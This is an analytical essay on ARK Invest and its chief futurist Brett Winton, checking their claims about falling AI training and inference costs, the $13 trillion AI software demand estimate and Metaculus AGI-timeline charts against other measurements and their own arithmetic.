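# Brett Winton and ARK Invest's public claims about AI costs, AGI timing and economic growth

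## Who writes for ARK, where they publish and what ARK stands to gain

ARK Investment Management LLC (ARK) is an asset manager based in St. Petersburg, Florida. Cathie Wood founded it in 2014 to invest only in disruptive innovation, which *ARK’s FAQ* defines as a technology-based product or service that changes an industry by making things simpler and more accessible while driving down costs. ARK manages about $30 billion, largely through exchange-traded funds (ETFs), portfolios whose shares anyone can buy and sell on a stock exchange. It publishes much of its research for free, while other asset managers tend to keep theirs for clients, so its views on artificial intelligence (AI) reach people who would never buy one of its funds.

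Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist, and his colleagues have argued that the cost of training AI models is falling at fifty times the pace of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in computer chips. They have also argued that forecasters keep shortening the expected wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in ARK's chart means a system that meets the criteria of one question on the forecasting website Metaculus. They expect world economic growth to average more than 7% a year in the late 2020s. If they are right, much ordinary business and government planning is badly off. They also work for a firm whose funds should do very well if their predictions come true.

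### Winton and his colleagues

Winton studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then worked as an analyst at the asset manager AllianceBernstein, where Wood ran portfolios built around broad themes. According to ARK Invest's *Meet ARK* page, his subjects there included carbon regulation, electric vehicles and the rise of Facebook. He joined ARK as director of research in January 2014, the month Wood registered the firm with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Milken Institute's *Brett Winton*, a speaker biography from his years in that post, he oversaw all of ARK's forecasts. These included robotaxis priced below the cash cost of driving oneself, a blood test under $300 for almost every early-stage cancer, and a market for AI software ten times the size of the existing software market.

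ARK Invest (2022) announced Winton's promotion to chief futurist on 7 September 2022, with immediate effect. His job is to produce long-term forecasts for technologies, asset classes and the world economy. He kept his seat on the investment committee of ARK's venture business, whose fund buys stakes in young private companies, so he also has a say in some of ARK's investments. The timing of the promotion drew some comment because ARK's flagship fund had lost 56% since January. Chen (2022), in *Cathie Wood’s Ark has a new plan to deal with its ETF*, quoted Eric Balchunas, an ETF analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence: "What Cathie is selling is the future." Balchunas also thought Winton would probably succeed Wood.

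James Wang, then an ARK analyst, compared the falling costs of training and running AI models with Moore's law in a 2020 article for the firm. He no longer appears on its staff page. Frank Downing, who joined from Deloitte's cloud engineering practice in 2021, now directs ARK's research on AI and cloud computing. Jozef Soja, who trained as a mathematician and joined in 2023, works on the same subjects. Sam Korus, at ARK since 2015, has covered robotics, energy storage and space. Nick Grous, who joined in 2018, covers consumer internet companies and financial technology. Of the six people still at the firm, only Wood has a degree in economics, and she worked earlier in her career as a chief economist.

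In *What We Think of ARK Innovation ETF*, the fund-rating firm Morningstar lists ARK's long struggle to develop and keep investment staff among its weaknesses. Turnover matters because an analyst who makes a forecast for 2030 can easily leave ARK before then, and someone else then has to defend or correct a calculation they didn't make.

### How a claim travels

Most of ARK's claims first appear as a thread on X or a chart in its weekly newsletter. The firm keeps a public list of its researchers' official X accounts, partly because so many fraudsters impersonate them. Longer arguments go into podcasts. On *For Your Innovation*, Wood or an analyst usually interviews the head of a company. Play Podcasts' *FYI* lists more than 300 episodes of the show. *The Brainstorm* is a weekly video series in which ARK's analysts react to the news. ARK makes it with the investing platform Public.com and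 also releases it in the *For Your Innovation* feed. Winton was Korus and Grous's guest for a discussion of world growth in *The Brainstorm*'s 73rd episode, ARK Invest's *Our Economic Growth Predictions*. ARK's analysts also appear as guests on other people's shows.

ARK publishes the surviving ideas once a year in *Big Ideas*, its free flagship report. ARK Invest (2026) released the tenth edition on 21 January, with thirteen ideas covering AI, robotics, energy, blockchain, space and biology. The next day, the trade paper InvestmentNews ran *Cathie Wood's ARK Invest predicts AI, other tech's great acceleration* (2026), which opened by suggesting that investors looking for an opportunity consider AI and the other technologies in the report. Interactive Brokers, an online broker, turned the report into a beginners' course, *ARK Invest*, in which Wood presents the whole report and Downing presents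 the part on AI infrastructure.

Wood is the most important link between ARK's analysts and the public. She appears on financial television and in interviews far more than they do, and most people encounter their findings through her one- or two-sentence summaries. Reporters then quote her, or quote the research directly. ETF Trends, for instance, repeated an ARK estimate that the cost of AI training halves about every nine months, and presented it as good news for ARK's Autonomous Technology & Robotics ETF. Other coverage is more critical. Morningstar's *8 Big Claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest Outlook* went through an earlier *Big Ideas* claim by claim, and answered ARK's case for Bitcoin with Morningstar's long-held view that the currency has no intrinsic value.

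ARK calls its practice of publishing early and often "open research". On its *Research Center* page, ARK says it publishes to enlighten investors and get feedback. In *Transparency* (2022), it argues that no single institution can hold all the knowledge that investing in new technology requires, so a firm does better to publish its assumptions and let outsiders challenge them. ARK recruits some of those outsiders as unpaid expert advisers, called "theme developers". It also posts its trades every day, whereas a traditional fund manager typically reports holdings once a quarter, with a delay of about six weeks.

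Some evidence suggests that outside feedback changes ARK's views. ETFdb reports that it led ARK to sell its shares in Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, and to favour companies with a rival method. But that question concerned two existing technologies, and an expert could answer it at once. Critics have much less evidence against which to test a forecast of world growth in 2030. ARK's openness is also limited, since it rates companies with what it describes as a proprietary scoring system. Free research is also good advertising, and the *Transparency* essay itself ran on a trade website as sponsored content.

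### Moore's law, Wright's law and the five platforms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, published it in 1936 after studying the cost of building aircraft: each time the total number ever built doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage. Investment Officer's *Wright's law* gives a simple case. If the thousandth aeroplane costs $1,000 and the rate is 15%, the two-thousandth costs $850 and the four-thousandth about $723. For most technologies the rate lies somewhere between 10% and 25%. In symbols, with $x$ for cumulative production and $C_1$ for the cost of the first unit,

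$$C(x) = C_1 \, x^{-b}, \qquad 2^{-b} = 1 - r,$$

where $r$ is the fall in cost per doubling. For $r = 0.15$, $b$ is about 0.23.

Our World in Data explains that Moore's law ties progress to time, while Wright's law ties it to experience. In practice they often give the same forecast. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, a constant fall in cost per doubling is also a constant fall per year. At the 15% rate, cost falls by about 8% a year if cumulative production doubles every two years, and by about 28% if it doubles twice a year. Predicting a date with Wright's law therefore requires a forecast of how much the world will build, and any error in that forecast carries over into the cost forecast.

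Winton has argued on an ARK Invest podcast that Wright's law is the better forecasting tool, and Wood made the same case in an interview for ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, saying that it seems to beat Moore's law even for semiconductors. The law appeals to investors because it implies a loop in which lower costs bring in buyers, more buyers mean more production, and more production lowers costs again. The strength of this loop is hard to measure because cost and production normally affect each other. The Second World War is a rare exception, since military need rather than price determined how much the United States built. According to the forecasting group RethinkX, researchers at Oxford used the wartime data and found that growing production explained about half of the fall in costs, while unspecified factors that changed with time explained the rest. If AI is similar, extra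 production leads to less progress than a pure Wright's law forecast would suggest.

Applying the law to AI also requires choosing a unit. For aeroplanes, the unit is one aeroplane. For AI hardware, analysts at ARK Invest defined a "relative unit of compute", which compares each chip's performance with that of a 2014 Nvidia processor, and then estimated how many of these units the industry had produced.

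Two kinds of AI cost, training and inference, come up constantly in this work. Training cost is the cost of producing a model of a stated capability. It can fall steeply even as the newest and largest model becomes more expensive to train, because developers spend the savings on more ambitious systems. Inference cost is the cost of running a model after training, and companies often quote it per million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The growth forecast is for real GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services that an economy produces for the market in a given period. A paid taxi ride counts towards real GDP, but when people drive themselves to work, only the fuel and other things they buy to do it count.

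All the forecasts rest on a theory about which technologies matter. Winton (2019), in *Disruptive Innovation*, named five "innovation platforms": AI, robotics, energy storage, DNA sequencing and blockchain. ARK has since widened the sequencing entry to "multiomics", which covers other biological molecules as well as DNA. To qualify, a technology must have steeply falling costs, be useful across many industries and serve as a base for further inventions (Winton leaves out quantum computing because its costs have fallen too slowly). ARK also claims that the platforms converge, meaning that progress in one creates demand for another. In Interactive Brokers' *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, a talk on this year's report, Winton gives the example of reusable rockets that carry computer chips into orbit, where they would run AI models on solar power. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026* measures such links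 by "Convergence Network Strength", which it reports rose 35% in 2025. The measure comes from what Winton calls a scoring exercise, in which ARK rates how far each technology is likely to speed up the others and how much growth should follow. The rise therefore means that ARK expected more from these connections than it had a year earlier. It is close to circular as evidence that growth is about to accelerate, because expected growth is one of the inputs.

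### The commercial interest and the funds' record

ARK's funds hold shares in companies that would gain if its forecasts came true. Tesla is the clearest case. It is building robotaxis, which play a large part in the growth forecast. ARK has long owned Tesla shares, and its analysts have published a forecast of $2,600 a share in 2029. ARK earns fees in proportion to the money in its funds, so it profits when its holdings rise. It also profits when the forecasts merely persuade people, because a convinced investor can buy a fund today, years before anyone can check a claim about 2030. Winton openly connects the forecasts to investing in his talk. He warns that the market value of companies outside the innovation platforms could shrink over the next five years, and advises that "everybody needs to make sure that they are positively exposed to innovation". He then forecasts that innovative companies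 and cryptocurrencies will make up over 60% of the world's market value by 2030.

ARK has an incentive to forecast large economic effects from AI. A forecast that AI would add half a percentage point to growth would be respectable economics, but it would give investors little reason to buy an ARK fund. This incentive doesn't show that any of ARK's calculations are wrong, and ARK does invest its funds' money in line with its forecasts.

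ARK's flagship fund, the ARK Innovation ETF, was the best-performing large global equity fund of 2020. It lost more than half its value in 2022, then ranked among the five best ETFs of 2025. Morningstar calculated that over the ten years to the end of 2023, ARK's funds together lost more of their investors' money than any other fund family's.

That record is poor evidence for or against the forecasts, because a fund can be right about a technology and still lose money on it. Morningstar concludes roughly this about ARK. It judges the firm's broad calls on AI, biotechnology and robotics often correct in direction, but its choice of companies and control of risk poor. ARK bought heavily into Teladoc, an online medical service, after the pandemic began, bought more as the shares sank, and finished selling only in 2024, near the bottom. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to technology. Chen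 attributed the losses of 2022 to inflation and rising interest rates, neither of which measures the cost of training an AI model. The good years are no better as evidence. By mid-2025 the flagship fund's second-largest holding was Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and a jump in its shares lifts the fund whether or not AI is getting cheaper or the world economy is growing faster.

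## The claim that AI costs are collapsing and demand will explode

### Fifty times Moore's law

James Wang made the cost claim in ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020). His training figures came from DAWNBench, a Stanford benchmark in which teams reported how much time and money they needed to train a standard model to a set accuracy. The model was ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Training it on rented cloud computers cost about $1,000 in 2017 and about $10 in 2019, and Wang expected it to fall to $1 by the end of 2020.

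The cost fell because the job took less time, not because chips got cheaper. Nvidia had tripled the price of its data-centre processor over three generations, and Amazon hadn't cut its rental price for the V100, Nvidia's leading chip, since 2017. Wang credited hardware designed for deep learning with a 16-fold gain over three years, and better software and training methods with another 8-fold. Together they make a 128-fold gain, which roughly matches the hundredfold fall in cost. But if both gains took three years, they come to about fivefold a year, whereas Wang reports tenfold.

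He also reported that the cost of classifying a billion images had fallen from $10,000 to $0.03 in two years. The $0.03 figure is hard to believe. ResNet-50 needs roughly 8 billion arithmetic operations per image, so a V100 running at its theoretical peak of 125 trillion operations per second would need about 18 hours to classify a billion images. At Amazon's price of about $3 an hour, that would cost more than $50. Cheaper chips and smaller models existed, but they would have to cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so I'd guess the units are wrong.

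The "50x" in the headline is a ratio of two totals. Over two years the cost fell a hundredfold, while Moore's law would have halved it, and 100 divided by 2 is 50. The problem is that this ratio depends on how long one waits. At exactly the same pace it is about 7 after one year and 2,500 after four. To compare speeds, one has to compare the exponents:

$$\frac{\log_2 100}{\log_2 2} \approx 6.6$$

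The cost halved 6.6 times in the time it would halve once under Moore's law, so it fell 6.6 times as fast. Wang gave a similar figure elsewhere in the article, where he wrote that the computing power used for training had risen tenfold every year and called this five times the rate of Moore's law. That is a hundredfold increase in two years, the same pace he called fifty times the rate of Moore's law in his headline.

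Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, criticized the data instead. One objection was that benchmark entries leave out the cost of finding a fast training schedule, the plan for adjusting a model's settings as it learns. A team might pay for many failed attempts before the $10 run it submits. Anyone who reuses the published recipe gets the low price, but a company with a new problem has to pay for its own search. Another objection was that Wang compared old hardware at 2017 prices with the best offer of 2019. I find this one weaker because any measure of falling costs compares old with new, though it matters if the 2017 entry was overpriced even then.

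The most damaging comment cited DAWNBench figures of $12.60 for September 2018 and $7.43 for March 2020, a fall of about 30% a year. That is a halving every two years, in line with Moore's law. It suggests that most of the hundredfold gain came in the benchmark's first year, when entrants were making the easy improvements. For the $1 forecast to come true, the cost would have had to fall sevenfold in the next nine months. Other commenters defended the overall trend, and later measurements mostly support them.

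### ARK's later rates

Wang's tenfold annual drop is a fall of 90% a year. In January 2022 Winton gave a much slower rate, saying that training costs were halving every nine months, or falling about 60% a year. Later that year ARK Invest estimated that hardware costs alone were falling 48% a year, which it matched to a Wright's law decline of 37.5% for each doubling of cumulative production. It then forecast that the performance of a 2014 Nvidia chip, which cost about $11,000 in 2014 and $59 in 2022, would cost 5 cents in 2030. That requires a fall of 59% a year rather than 48%, so ARK was also assuming that production would speed up.

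By 2024 ARK put the fall in training costs at 75% a year. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) broke the expected gain for that year into ordinary chip progress, Nvidia's lead over Moore's law, a better balance between model size and training data, and other software improvements. In a January 2025 ARK newsletter, *Starlink Is Riding Down Wright's Law's Cost Curve* (2025), Frank Downing attributed about half of the fall to hardware and half to software. Flash attention, for instance, speeds up the training of GPT models 2.8-fold, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check, speeds up inference two- to threefold.

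ARK has raised its estimate of how fast inference costs are falling every year. Its 2024 figure of 86% came from OpenAI's list prices for GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it measures what customers paid. OpenAI's own costs may have fallen faster or slower.

| ARK's estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Training ResNet-50 | 90% | 3.6 months |
| January 2022 | Training | 60% | 9 months |
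| 2022 | AI hardware only | 48% | 13 months |
| 2024 | Training | 75% | 6 months |
| 2024 | Inference | 86% | 4.2 months |
| January 2025 | Inference | 90% | 3.6 months |
| 2026 | Inference, typical benchmark | 95% | 2.8 months |
| 2026 | Inference, one combined index | over 99% | under 2 months |

The two rates for 2026 differ because ARK held performance fixed in different ways. *AI Infrastructure* (Downing and Soja, 2026), which gives the higher rate, compares the prices of models that score above 40 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $28.90 per million tokens at that level, and its small open model gpt-oss-20B later cost $0.10. *AI Productivity* (Downing and Soja, 2026), which gives the lower rate, measures how fast the price of scoring at least 50% fell on each of nine separate benchmarks. Those rates range from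 58% to 99.7%, with a median of 95%.

That range is wider than it looks in percentages. A 58% fall makes a model 2.4 times cheaper, while a 99.7% fall makes it more than 300 times cheaper. Prices have not come close to collapsing for a buyer who cares about the benchmark where they fell most slowly.

### What other researchers have measured

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured prices in much the same way and also found a wide range of declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the milestone. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, or 97.5%. Epoch warned that the fastest drops were all recent and might not last. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the cost of reaching a given score on one coding test halved every 1 to 2.4 months, depending on how the author fitted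 the trend line.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates a slower decline, with the price of a fixed level of performance falling 80% to 90% (5 to 10 times) each year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold drop. ARK's rates of decline in inference costs for 2024 and January 2025 fit this estimate well. ARK's 95% figure is within Epoch's range, while its "more than 99%" figure matches one of the faster cases.

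ARK's figure of a 75% annual fall in training costs also looks about right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that the computation needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, halves every nine months. That estimate covers only algorithms. Combined with ARK's figure of a 48% annual fall in hardware costs, it gives a total fall of about 79% a year. The uncertainty is large, because the 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which gives a total fall of 63% to 94% a year.

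Some studies find much slower declines, mainly because they hold something else fixed, such as a model's market tier or its size. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is a fall of 47% and 36% a year. But today's economy models are far better than those of 2023, so buyers gain more than the fall in price shows. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) forecast that running a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, or only about 37% less each year. Because the forecast holds the model's size fixed, it leaves out one of the main sources of savings, which is that smaller models become able to do what only large ones could do before.

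Falling prices don't mean that companies spend less on AI. *The Price of Progress* also finds that the cost of running frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, is rising 3- to 18-fold a year. In his talk on ARK Invest's *AI Productivity* chapter, Soja acknowledges that the price of the best models has stayed roughly stable, while the price of matching last year's performance has fallen by over 90%. Even with a stable price per token, a company's bill can grow if it uses AI agents, which Gartner estimates use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot.

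This distinction came up in May 2026 on a Milken Institute panel, *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026), when the writer Sebastian Mallaby questioned Wood's talk of falling costs, pointing out that capital spending on AI was "off the charts". She replied with ARK's rates: training costs down 75%, inference costs down "up to 95 percent", and a 54% fall in the combined cost of hardware and software for each cumulative doubling. Both were right, because Mallaby was talking about total spending rather than unit costs.

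Several publications have repeated ARK's estimates without adding evidence of their own. *What I Read* (2021), a blog of reading notes, copied Wang's ResNet-50 numbers, including the $1 forecast. ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030*, from a cryptocurrency news site, repeated the 75% and 95% figures. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the 99% figure in a newsletter essay also called *Big Ideas 2026*, along with ARK's finding that the price of a fixed coding ability fell from $3.50 to $0.32 per million tokens in eight months. Lloyds Bank's *Five charts showing why AI is here to stay* also used the 99% figure, but kept ARK's qualification that only "some measures" show it.

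### From cheap tokens to $13 trillion

ARK expects falling costs to increase total spending. In its *AI Infrastructure*, Downing appeals to the Jevons paradox, in which people find so many new uses for a resource as it becomes cheaper to use that they consume more of it overall. His evidence is that traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, grew 25-fold from December 2024 to the start of 2026.

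For spending to rise, though, use has to grow faster than prices fall. If every token had become 95% cheaper, a 25-fold increase in use would have raised spending by only a quarter. If every token had become 99% cheaper, spending would have fallen by three quarters. In fact, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's from $1 billion to $9 billion. I think this is because customers mostly moved to better models at about the old price, rather than buying last year's capability at a discount. If so, future revenue depends much more on what people will pay for new capabilities than on how cheap the old ones get, and ARK's cost curves are little help in predicting that.

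Winton put a number on demand in a thread of October 2024. He started with $30 trillion of wages for knowledge workers, assumed that AI would make them 4.5 times as productive by 2030, and assumed that software companies would capture 10% of the value. He arrived at about $13 trillion a year of demand for AI software. The numbers fit only if the 10% applies to everything the workers produce:

$$30 \times 4.5 \times 0.10 = 13.5$$

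But the workers were already producing $30 trillion before the software arrived. The value that AI adds is the difference, and 10% of that is smaller:

$$30 \times (4.5 - 1) \times 0.10 = 10.5$$

The 2026 version fixes this. Downing and Soja assume that vendors capture 10% of the new economic surplus, and add that to the $1.43 trillion the world already spends on software each year. In their most aggressive scenario, AI automates 81% of knowledge work and creates a surplus of $117 trillion, which again gives a total of $13 trillion, but this is now the highest of three estimates. The other two are $7 trillion and $3.4 trillion, and Soja mentions only those two in his talk.

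The wage bill is the safest of the three inputs. Soja still puts it at about $30 trillion today and expects it to exceed $45 trillion by 2030 on current trends, so Winton's figure was cautious.

The 4.5 figure is much more speculative. To reach it, AI would have to do the work that now takes up 78% of the time behind today's output. Soja cites an OpenAI study in which ChatGPT saves the average user 50 minutes a day, which would make someone who works eight hours a day about 12% more productive. It would be a mistake to assume this gain will stay the same, because ARK says the length of task that AI agents can reliably finish grew fivefold in 2025. But the 4.5 figure is supposed to be an average over all knowledge workers, including those whose employers are slow to change.

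It is also hard to reconcile with ARK's own growth forecast. Making $30 trillion of work 4.5 times as productive adds $105 trillion of output. But in the January 2025 newsletter, ARK forecast that world GDP would rise from $127 trillion to just over $190 trillion by 2030, an increase of about $63 trillion from all causes. Some of the gain could come as leisure or other benefits that GDP doesn't count, but those benefits would have to be worth at least $40 trillion.

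The 10% capture rate is the input I trust least. Soja values the 50 minutes at $47 a day, or roughly $990 over a month of 21 working days. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, so OpenAI would capture about 2% of that value. With a 2% capture rate, Winton's calculation gives $2.1 trillion.

Business customers may pay more than that, but competition pushes prices down. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst on the Milken Institute panel, argued that AI models could end up like mobile networks, whose traffic grew many thousandfold while the operators' share prices stayed roughly flat for 25 years. He sees no network effect that would tie customers to one model, so several companies may have to sell nearly the same thing with no control over its price. Downing similarly wrote in the newsletter that much of the value would probably return to users as lower prices and better performance.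 That is a reason to expect less than $13 trillion.

### Data centres on Earth and in orbit

ARK's spending forecast has done better so far. Downing and Soja expect annual spending on data-centre systems (servers, networking and storage, but not buildings or power) to rise from about $500 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. That implies growth of about 23% a year, slower than the 29% a year since the launch of ChatGPT. ForkLog reported that ARK had raised the 2030 figure to $1.5 trillion by March 2026. That is still less than the $1.7 trillion of revenue by 2030 that ARK predicted in 2022 for AI hardware alone.

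For 2026, Downing cited market estimates of nearly $600 billion for data-centre systems. He and Soja also expected the large cloud companies' total capital spending, which unlike the first figure includes buildings, to exceed $500 billion, and it easily did. JPMorganChase cites a February Reuters report of about $650 billion, Evans gave a figure of $700 billion to $800 billion in May, and in October Fortune reported plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totalling up to $740 billion. ARK was, if anything, too cautious about the scale of the build-out. But this spending reflects what the companies expect to earn from AI, and they could be wrong. Downing himself allows that the market might overheat before 2030.

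Winton thinks demand for computing will outgrow the places where companies can build data centres. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026* (2026) describes data centres as running into "earthly scaling constraints", and proposes the solar-powered computing in orbit that Winton uses as an example of convergence. In ARK's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, Wood calls this a fairly new idea at ARK, inspired by Elon Musk. In his talk for Interactive Brokers, Winton compares a satellite with the parts of a data centre it would replace, which are everything except the chips. The satellite needs no land, building permit or gas turbines. He concludes that orbital computing would be cost-competitive and perhaps cheaper, and that it could raise demand for reusable rockets to 60 times what ARK had expected SpaceX to need for Starlink, its satellite internet service.

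The advantages are real, but Winton gives no launch price and no estimate for cooling, which is difficult in a vacuum because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it away. Repairs and upgrades are also harder in orbit. On the ground, a technician can replace a failed processor, or a whole rack when better chips arrive, and ARK estimates that the cost of AI hardware halves about every 13 months. An operator in orbit could still send up the software improvements Downing describes, but would have to keep using the old chips until the next launch.

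## The chart of shrinking forecasts for AGI

### A hundredfold gain in present value

In the spring of 2022, while training costs were falling, Metaculus users sharply cut their estimates of how long AGI would take. Winton posted on 17 May that the estimated time had fallen by 60 to 70% in two months. He wrote that this could change the present value of real GDP about 100-fold at a discount rate of 10%.

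The size of the fall depends on which Metaculus question is used, the one about general AI or the one about a weaker system. For the general question, 80,000 Hours' *Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought?* reports that the median forecast dropped from 2055 to 2040, which cut the wait by 45%, from 33 years to 18. (The drop was 11 years instead of 15 when forecasters with better records counted for more.) For the weaker question, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* gives an earlier forecast of October 2042, about 20 years away. A cut of 60 to 70% would leave 6 to 8 years, so Winton may have been using the weaker question.

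Present value is what a future sum is worth today. At a 10% discount rate, $110 next year is worth $100 now, and $100 in 48 years is worth about $1. So if AGI brought a fixed stream of output, it would have to arrive about 48 years sooner for that stream to be worth 100 times as much. The forecast wait can't have shortened by 48 years, because it was only 33 years long.

The figure makes more sense if AGI raises the growth rate. Suppose the economy grows 3% a year before AGI and at a rate $g$ afterwards. If AGI comes $T$ years sooner, output on every date after the original arrival is larger by a factor of

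$$\left(\frac{1+g}{1.03}\right)^{T}.$$

Growth of 30% a year is enough for a factor of 100 in 20 years. With the 15-year shift on the general question, growth would have to be 40% a year.

But if growth stays above the discount rate forever, each year's output has a higher present value than the previous year's, and the total is infinite. A finite answer needs a cut-off date and depends heavily on which date is chosen. With 40% growth and AGI moved from 2055 to 2040, counting output up to 2100 does give a 100-fold gain, but counting it only up to 2055 gives about a fivefold gain. With the 2100 cut-off, the world economy grows to a billion times its 2022 size, and more than 90% of the present value comes from the 2090s.

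Metaculus users expect much slower growth than this. Their median forecast for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, though only 35 people have answered. If growth stayed at that rate, no cut-off would be needed, and moving AGI from 2055 to 2040 would raise the present value of GDP by about 29%.

### Growth of 30 to 50% a year

Wood reposted Winton's claim on 22 May and added that breakthroughs in AGI could accelerate GDP growth from 3–5% a year to 30–50% within 6 to 12 years. Winton had written about the value of future output under a stated discount rate, while Wood's post was about how fast people's incomes might soon rise and included no calculation for readers to check.

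The reception was mostly mocking. The Deep Dive (2022), a Canadian markets site, collected replies. One person asked for research on any place that had grown so fast ("any country/any planet works"), and another pointed out that nominal GDP can easily grow 30 to 50% a year during hyperinflation. The best reply came from someone who asked how AGI would double all productivity every two years, which is roughly what 40% annual growth means. The site also cited ARK's forecast that bitcoin would exceed $1 million by 2030 as a reason to doubt ARK's arithmetic.

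TipRanks, a stock research site, reported that Winton had attributed the shorter wait to "chaotic macroeconomic conditions". His post gave no such cause, and inflation or falling share prices seem unlikely to bring AGI closer. New AI systems are a much more likely explanation. 80,000 Hours pointed to PaLM, a Google language model that could explain jokes, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. DeepMind had also just presented Gato, a single system trained on 604 tasks. Nando de Freitas, a research director there, said on 14 May that "the game is over" and that only scaling up remained. Three days later, he answered "far still" when asked how far AI was from passing a real Turing test.

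Wood's forecast period runs from 2028 to 2034, so it hasn't started yet. ARK's current forecast for the late 2020s, which Winton gave as "more than 7%" in his Interactive Brokers talk, is far lower than Wood's.

### From 80 years to 8

The best-known version of the argument is a chart in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024*, under the heading "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated". It plots the expected number of years until the launch of a general AI system, using Metaculus data up to 3 January 2024. The labelled values are 80, 50, 34, 18 and 8 years. ARK marked four events along the line: OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3, Google's demonstration of its conversational model LaMDA 2, and the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

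The 80-year figure is the least well supported on the chart. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, after OpenAI had announced GPT-3, so there was no earlier crowd forecast on this question to average. ARK says in small print that some of the lines are its own estimates, derived from forecasts for a weaker benchmark. In early 2020 the forecast for that benchmark was 2050, according to The Decoder, which was 30 years away. ARK's starting value therefore depends on how it converted forecasts for the weaker benchmark into forecasts for general AI. A similar graph in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* starts at 50 years.

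The launches also only loosely indicate what changed the forecast. The step from 34 years to 18 matches the fall in spring 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out.

ARK extended the line in two ways. If the forecast is "well tuned", the expected arrival date stays the same and the wait shrinks by one year each year. The forecast wait was eight years in January 2024, so AGI would arrive in early 2032. If "forecast error continues", the wait shrinks much faster. It had fallen tenfold in about four and a half years from the middle of 2019, or by half every 16 months. At that rate, three more halvings would bring it to one year, the bottom of the chart's scale, around the start of 2028. At the steeper rate since early 2022, it would reach one year in autumn 2026.

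The chart spread quickly. CleanTechnica's *Are You Ready To Invest In Disruptive Innovation?* (2024) repeated the chart's heading as one of ARK's findings. Diamandis and his co-host Salim Ismail discussed the chart on their podcast that February. Ray Data Co's *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech* (2024), a summary of the episode, criticized the timeline for coming from "bullish sources", including ARK.

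Wood was a guest on the same podcast three weeks later. Ray Data Co's summary of the episode, *The Coming Bitcoin Surge w/ Cathie Wood* (2024), describes the data as a survey of futurists who thought AGI was 80 years away in 2019 and 8 years away now. Metaculus is open to anyone, and its users weren't answering this question in 2019. The summary nevertheless calls the numbers a concrete measure of how fast consensus is shifting. An article by Salis on the website AIgazine describes the chart, including both projections, and links each revision to a particular product release. It doesn't credit ARK, so it gives readers no way to find the chart's small print.

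### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

The question asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a single unified software system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can exchange text, images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, when given suitable robotic hardware;
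- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on the first attempt.

*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, defines "adversarial" to mean that the judges know how to ask difficult questions and are trying to unmask the computer. The system must also be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its answers or report its progress as it builds the car.

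The two written tests are no longer much of an obstacle. The best models have averaged above 90% on MMLU since 2024, although the minimum for every subject is harder to meet because the answer keys for a few, notably virology, contain many mistakes. Models now solve programming problems much harder than those in APPS. It is less clear whether they would pass the Turing test. Current models can hold a convincing conversation, but two hours with hostile experts is a severe test, and developers generally train models to admit to being AI. Assembling the model car is probably the hardest part, since robotics has lagged behind language models.

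80,000 Hours argues that the definition is too strict, because a system could do most remote office work and still fail to build a toy Ferrari, and also too lenient, because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. This is a serious problem for Winton's use of the forecast. His present-value calculation is about when AI transforms the economy, which could happen years before or after a system meets the definition.

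### Whether forecast errors should continue

ARK's second projection assumes that forecasters will keep being surprised in the same direction. A good forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable. If you already know that you'll think AGI is more likely next year, you should think so now. In symbols, if $P_t$ is today's probability that AGI arrives by 2030, then

$$P_t = \mathbb{E}_t[P_{t+1}].$$

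Strictly, this rule applies to probabilities, not to a median date, which can drift a little even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But the rule gives no reason to expect the forecast time to AGI to halve every 16 months. Several downward revisions in a row don't prove that the forecasters are biased. Metaculus users may have gradually absorbed one big lesson, that larger language models kept getting better. To extrapolate the revisions, ARK needs independent evidence that the crowd errs systematically.

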